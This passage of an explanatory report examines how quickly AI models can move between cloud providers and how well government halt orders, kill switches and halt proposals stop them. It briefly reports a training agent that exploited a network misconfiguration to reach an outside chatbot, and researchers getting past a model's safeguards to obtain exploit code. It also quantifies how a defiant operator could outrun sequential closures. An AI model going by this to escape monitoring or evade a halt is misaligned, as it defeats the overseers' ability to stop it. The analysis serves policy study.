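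Machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. A model on one of them could in principle have kept answering requests, but the product around it could fail because it also needed a database or a login service. Starting replacement machines in the same region was difficult for most of the day. AWS rejected many requests with an "insufficient capacity" error even though the machines existed, because its management software had lost track of them. Many customers couldn't sign in to the AWS console for the first hour and a half, and they couldn't open a support case for almost three hours.

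SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and Amazon's assistant Alexa+ among the affected services. Perplexity clearly waited for AWS to recover. Its status updates, collected in IsDown's *Outage in Perplexity* (2025), begin at 06:54, six minutes after the AWS fault. In them, Perplexity said it was working with AWS on a fix, and it reported most services back at 09:40, the same minute that customers' connections to DynamoDB fully recovered. Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025) puts this first outage at 3 hours and 2 minutes. Errors returned in the afternoon and ended at 17:34, according to IsDown. LatestLY's *Perplexity and Comet Browser Back Online After AWS Outage* reports that Perplexity's chief executive then thanked users for waiting.

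Other AI companies also waited for AWS to recover. DataRobot (2025), which runs a managed AI cloud, told users that its engineers were in contact with AWS and closed the incident at 22:11. Modal, a platform for running models on GPUs, recovered after AWS did, according to IsDown's *Outage in Modal Labs* (2025).

Some customers of other cloud services did move, but they had prepared for it. Temporal, which keeps track of long-running tasks for other companies' software, switched customers to unaffected regions if they already had a set-up covering several regions or clouds (Temporal, 2025). Some customers of Snowflake, a data platform, also switched regions (Snowflake, *INC0145263*, 2025). Both cases involved moving data and tasks in progress, which is harder than starting another copy of a model.

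Hosting a service elsewhere didn't always protect it. incident.io, which makes software for handling outages, ran on Google Cloud, but its alerts, some logins and its AI note taker still had problems because they relied on suppliers hosted at AWS, according to a summary by Plushcap. A company that moves its model should therefore also check where its suppliers are hosted.

### Why most services waited

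Whether to move during an outage comes down to a simple calculation:

net gain from moving = (remaining outage − time to move) × loss per hour − cost of moving there and back

Suppose a company loses $10,000 for each hour offline, needs eight hours to move and spends $30,000 on moving there and back. In a 14.5-hour outage, moving at once avoids 6.5 hours offline and saves $65,000, or $35,000 after moving costs. In a three-hour outage, the old provider is back before the move is finished, so the money spent on moving doesn't reduce the loss.

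The company doesn't know at the start how long the outage will last. If one outage in ten lasts 14.5 hours and the rest last three, moving immediately saves $6,500 on average, far less than the move costs. Waiting is the better choice in that case, even though the company will sometimes regret it. It can still begin the cheap steps immediately, such as requesting GPUs elsewhere and downloading the weights.

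Moving back is a large part of the work. Once customers use the backup, it collects new records that the old database doesn't have, and someone has to merge the two. Temporal finished returning customers to their usual regions about two days after the outage ended, except those who had asked to stay.

Perplexity still depended on AWS the following spring. On 8 May 2026, an AWS fault affected a small percentage of Perplexity's users for 3 hours and 59 minutes, and the company again worked with AWS on a fix, according to Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2026). For a business that can survive a few hours offline, waiting for the provider to fix a fault may well be cheaper than keeping a second complete service ready.

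When a provider closes permanently, moving is worthwhile for any customer that wants to stay in business, because the service won't come back there and the customer won't have to move back later. The decision is harder when a provider suddenly goes offline without saying whether it will return, for example because it has run out of money. A sensible rule is to start preparing immediately and complete the move if no credible recovery time is available within a few hours.

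### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch cloud providers since 12 September 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), most companies that sell software, platforms or infrastructure as a cloud service to EU customers must comply. The Act sets the limits below (EUR-Lex). The example assumes that a customer gives notice on 1 March 2027 and the provider uses all the time the Act allows.

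| Stage | Limit | Ends in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months | 1 May |
| Transition to the new provider | At most 30 days | 31 May |
| Access to the old data | At least another 30 days | 30 June |

If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and can set a transition of up to seven months, which in the example could last until 1 December. The customer can also extend the transition once. Throughout the transition, the provider must keep the service running and give reasonable help.

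These limits don't slow an emergency move, because the customer can start the model elsewhere on the first day. They help more with the slower parts of the move, because the old database stays available while the customer copies and checks it.

Two months is the longest notice a provider can demand from a departing customer, but the switching rules set no minimum notice for a provider that closes its own service. A customer facing a shutdown like CUDO's could still try to use its switching rights, but those rights may not help much against a company about to dismantle its servers.

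The rules may also become weaker for older contracts. The European Commission has proposed exempting custom-made services and smaller providers from most of the switching obligations if the customer signed by 12 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The exemptions could cover many small GPU providers. Two European Parliament committees want to delete them because they could lock customers in for years. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament probably won't settle its own position until February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the existing rules still apply.

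### The fee for taking out 1 TB

Li and colleagues list transfer fees of $0.02 to $0.14 per GB, so taking 1 TB out of a cloud region costs $20 to $140. AWS gives customers 100 GB free each month, according to TechRound, and an allowance of that size would cut the bill to between $18 and $126. That is at most about two hours' rent for the 32 H100s that ran Kimi K3.

A company with 50 TB of customer files would pay $1,000 to $7,000 without the allowance. Copying the files at 0.1 GB per second would take almost six days, longer than CUDO's public notice. For an offline service, the copying time is usually a much bigger problem than the fee.

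EU providers can currently charge a departing customer only the costs directly linked to the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they will be banned from charging for it at all, according to *switching charge*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers data-transfer fees but not penalties for ending a contract early, which can be far larger if the customer has committed to a year of GPU rental.

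AWS, Google and Microsoft have offered free transfers to departing customers since 2024, but Microsoft requires the customer to cancel all its Azure subscriptions, according to FAST LTA (2026), and TechRound reports that AWS and Google require an application and approval. In an emergency, paying $140 is probably better than waiting for approval. FAST LTA also notes that the EU ban doesn't cover ordinary outgoing traffic. A company that regularly copies its data to a second provider as a precaution may therefore keep paying for those transfers after January.

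## Redeployment speed and orders to stop an AI system

A halt order is an instruction from a government, or a decision agreed among companies, to stop running an AI system. An operator who has a model's weights and can move it in under an hour may be able to ignore an order that reaches only one provider. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline, and customers could not restart them elsewhere because they did not have the weights.

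### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

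On Friday 12 June at 13:00 Eastern time, officials told Anthropic to withdraw the models within 90 minutes, according to an unnamed source quoted by Axios and relayed in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). A formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 17:21. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access without a licence, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, but did not order a complete shutdown. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

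Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even checking each customer's passport might not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that a customer's internal tools can pass requests from foreign staff to the model.

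The best public measurement of the shutdown's speed comes from a script run by the programmer Simon Willison, which sent Fable a short message about once a minute (Willison, 2026). The last answer arrived at 21:57:59, and the next attempt failed at 21:59:00. Willison therefore lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and nine hours after the officials' first contact, though other users may have lost access at different times. The switch-off took about a minute at most for his account, so nearly all of the nine hours passed before it.

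The government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations on 26 June, over 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, after 18 to 19 days offline, and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud soon afterwards. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

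### Why customers had nowhere to move Fable

Fable's weights are closed, so customers can't download them. Customers could send requests to Fable through Anthropic or one of three large clouds, but all four routes required Anthropic's permission. A company with available GPUs, an approved account and a tested container image at another provider would still have had no checkpoint to load, so it couldn't have run Fable there.

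Customers could only switch to a different model. The error message that Willison received recommended Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit demonstration that had worried the government. Anthropic had an interest in showing this, but if the report is right, the ability that prompted the order was still available in other models.

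An open-weight model would have been much harder to withdraw. The order came three days after Fable's release. Within three days of Kimi K3's release, Baseten, DigitalOcean, Umans and Hyperstack had run it on machines that Moonshot AI did not control. If Moonshot had then closed its own service and deleted the checkpoint from its Hugging Face page, all four companies would still have had their copies.

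The blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote that the shutdown may be "an argument for open weights", because they leave less control in one place. That favours users, but a government that wants to stop a dangerous model would see it as a problem.

### OpenAI's 35-second stop

A company that has prepared can stop a model much faster than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes a central system for stopping research jobs among the company's safety measures. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

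According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, Control Room works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a job even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35-second delay occurs because machines store the result of a permission check for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The decision to stop can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after about two and a half hours. Ten days earlier, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's responders were supposed to pause activity unless they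 could identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule already applied to this job, the stop took about five times as long as it should have. Control Room can shorten only the time between the decision and the stop.

OpenAI can stop its research jobs this quickly because it runs the software on all the machines, has a list of the jobs and can decide alone. Nobody has that control over the rental market. Each of the hundreds of GPU providers can disconnect its own machines but may not know which model is running on them, or even who is using a sublet node. Stopping a model across the market in 35 seconds would require a shared record of which machines run it, a way to send all the providers an order at once, and legal authority in every country where they operate.

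### Closing providers one after another

Without such a system, a government might close off one provider at a time. Suppose a closure hits the service every D hours, and each move to another provider takes T hours, with T less than D. In each period of D hours, the service is down for T hours and then runs until the next closure, so

share of time offline = T / D

If a move takes 45 minutes and a closure comes every 24 hours, the service is offline for 0.75 / 24 = 3.1% of the time, so an AI agent that would otherwise work all day loses 45 minutes. The next table uses move times from earlier sections.

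| Time for one move | Closure every 6 hours | Closure every 24 hours | Closure every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes (small model, everything prepared) | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 45 minutes | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 4 h 40 min (Kimi K3, slow download) | 78% | 19% | 2.8% |
| 3 days (waiting for a new account) | Always offline | Always offline | 43% |

"Always offline" assumes that each closure also affects the provider the operator is about to move to. If it doesn't, the operator can finish the move.

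A government has to find the service again before it can close it again, which limits how often it can do so. If a move takes T hours, and finding and closing the service takes L hours after it restarts, then the interval between closures is D = T + L, and the service is offline for T / (T + L) of the time. With a 45-minute move, the government has to find and close the service within 45 minutes of every restart to keep it offline half of the time, and within five minutes to keep it offline 90% of the time.

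The June withdrawal shows how hard it would be to keep the service offline. Suppose a government found the service and delivered a letter the moment it restarted, and the provider then took 4 hours and 38 minutes to comply, as Anthropic did. The service would be offline for 45 minutes out of every 323 (45 + 278), or 14% of the time. A provider that could stop the service in 35 seconds could raise this to almost 99%, but only if finding the service and deciding to close it took no time.

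### Stopping every provider together

If every provider that could run the model stops it at the same time, the service stays offline until the order ends, whether a move takes eight minutes or three days. Fable's customers were in this position because Anthropic's decision led everyone who could supply the model to stop.

An order to stop an AI system can work even if providers carry it out at different times. If some take an hour and others take six, a service may move from a fast provider to a slow one and run for a few more hours, but it has no provider left once the last one has acted. That delay hardly matters for a halt meant to last a year, though it could matter a great deal if the system is attacking a hospital's computers at the time.

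Gaps in an order's coverage are worse than delays because they last. Suppose there are a million rental GPUs, an order covers 95% of them, and 2% of the other 50,000 are free. Those 1,000 free GPUs could hold 31 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 H100s each, if enough of them are linked. The order would largely succeed against a service that had used 100,000 GPUs, which would lose 99% of its capacity, but it would fail against an operator who needs only one copy.

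### Testing the assumptions

The T/D formula treats T as fixed, which is reasonable only when GPUs are available. In the tight market of September 2026, finding GPUs alone could have taken days, and the service would have been offline for much longer than 3% of the time. A closure that displaces many other customers has the same effect. T can also fall after the first move, because the operator has corrected the configuration and knows which steps fail. An estimate based on a single move could be too high or too low.

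The formula also assumes that the operator wants to keep the system running. Most companies have a known address, staff and a bank account, and would probably obey a lawful order even if they thought it mistaken. Anthropic called the June order a misunderstanding and complied the same day. The speed of a move does not matter for such an operator, because an order addressed to the company takes effect at every provider at once, as long as the company also turns off any automatic failover. Sequential closures are realistic only if the operator is hidden, refuses to obey or is outside the government's reach.

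An operator needs a working model hub only if it has no copy of the weights. If a government had the checkpoint removed from the main hubs on the first day, an operator who had never downloaded it might be unable to start. Redeployment would take very long for anyone who relied on the hub for each move. Mirrors and private copies make removal less effective, and there are more of them the longer a model has been public.

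The formula overestimates downtime for operators who prepare in advance, because it assumes that the service runs at one provider and that nothing has been copied elsewhere. Storing weights at a second provider shortens T, and running full replicas there avoids the outage. Many businesses make such arrangements to protect themselves against power cuts and bankruptcies, so having one does not show whether an operator intends to defy an order.

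### What published halt proposals assume

The most detailed proposals come from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that the world should build an "off switch" (the ability to monitor and restrict AI development) and then probably use it for a long halt.

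This switch would mainly restrict training. MIRI describes its example of an international agreement, published in November 2025, as centred on limiting the scale of training and restricting some research. Barnett, who works on the same team, describes a similar plan in which countries ban training above a set amount of computing power and move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Existing models could keep running, because the plan assumes that they aren't catastrophically dangerous. Moving an inference workload from one provider to another in 45 minutes would therefore not break the rules.

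Under this plan, governments would spend years tracking new chips from the factory, locating old ones and checking each other's compliance, so that they could act on a known list of data centres. As a last resort, Barnett suggests, they could switch off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. The shutdown would also stop useful inference.

The plan becomes much harder to carry out if someone has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models. The monitoring would also have to cover every small cluster that could run the dangerous model. For a model of Kimi K3's size, that could mean a single node of eight B300s. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that it would be far easier never to train such a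 model.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes a plan for a world that reacts late. Governments would first deal with the immediate emergency and then set up global monitoring of computing power. The paper also rates how ready each tool is:

| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips | High |
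| Limiting the release of open weights | High |
| Gathering chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Controls built into the chips | Low |
| Monitoring by software | Low |

"High" means only that no technical obstacle remains. A kill switch may be easy to build, but hundreds of providers would still have to install it, and governments would have to agree on who may use it.

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying an advanced model. MIRI called the bill an exciting step. Testing before deployment avoids the problem of redeployment, as long as the developer still has the only copy of the model.

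### The case for acting through providers

GPU providers are well placed to enforce an order to stop an AI system because they control the machines it runs on. A provider can cut off a customer who ignores written demands, uses a false name or lives abroad. It can also act without the developer's help, which matters for an open-weight model whose developer no longer controls the copies.

Barnett notes that a relatively small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. An order covering these would miss many small providers but could still remove most of the capacity for running large services.

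This works best if the danger depends on scale. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem, according to 日本時事新聞. In Umans' tests, 16 B300 GPUs served 64 simultaneous Kimi K3 requests. At that rate, 10,000 agents making one request each would need about 2,500 GPUs. An operator would struggle to find that many at small providers in an afternoon, and such an order would be easy to notice. Scale may also matter for models that become more capable when they run for longer. If dangerous results from these models require a lot of computing power, Barnett argues, they may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

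Even an incomplete halt can gain time. If restoring a large service takes a week, a government can use the week to warn likely targets, repair vulnerable software or find the operator. Slow account checks and minimum rental terms would lengthen the delay, though they also annoy legitimate customers.

### Why a halt may come too late for open weights

Scale offers no protection if a single copy of the model is dangerous. Closures that take Hyperstack's slow Kimi K3 server offline 3% of the time would only reduce its output from about 500,000 to 485,000 tokens a day. To stop such a copy, governments would need to reach every provider with a few suitable machines, including those in countries that don't cooperate. They would also need to reach privately owned GPUs, which orders to rental companies don't affect.

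Providers also have trouble stopping one model without stopping everything else. If they can't tell which nodes run it, a government has to choose between inspecting customers' work and also shutting down customers who aren't running the model. Switching off a million rental GPUs would cost about $94 million a day in rent at AIMultiple's median H100 price of $3.92 an hour, and the businesses that depend on them would probably lose much more. A government might accept these losses for a day in an emergency, but is unlikely to accept them for a year.

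Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model's weights as almost impossible to reverse. Even if the developer never released the model, other countries could not verify that every copy had been deleted. The paper on technical requirements reaches a similar conclusion about open release and calls limits on it essential for most of the halt plans it reviews.

Whether it is worthwhile to act through providers therefore depends on how many GPUs the model needs to cause harm. Closing the large providers could work even after release if the model is harmful only when it runs as thousands of agents. If a single node is enough, the decision that matters is whether to publish the weights.
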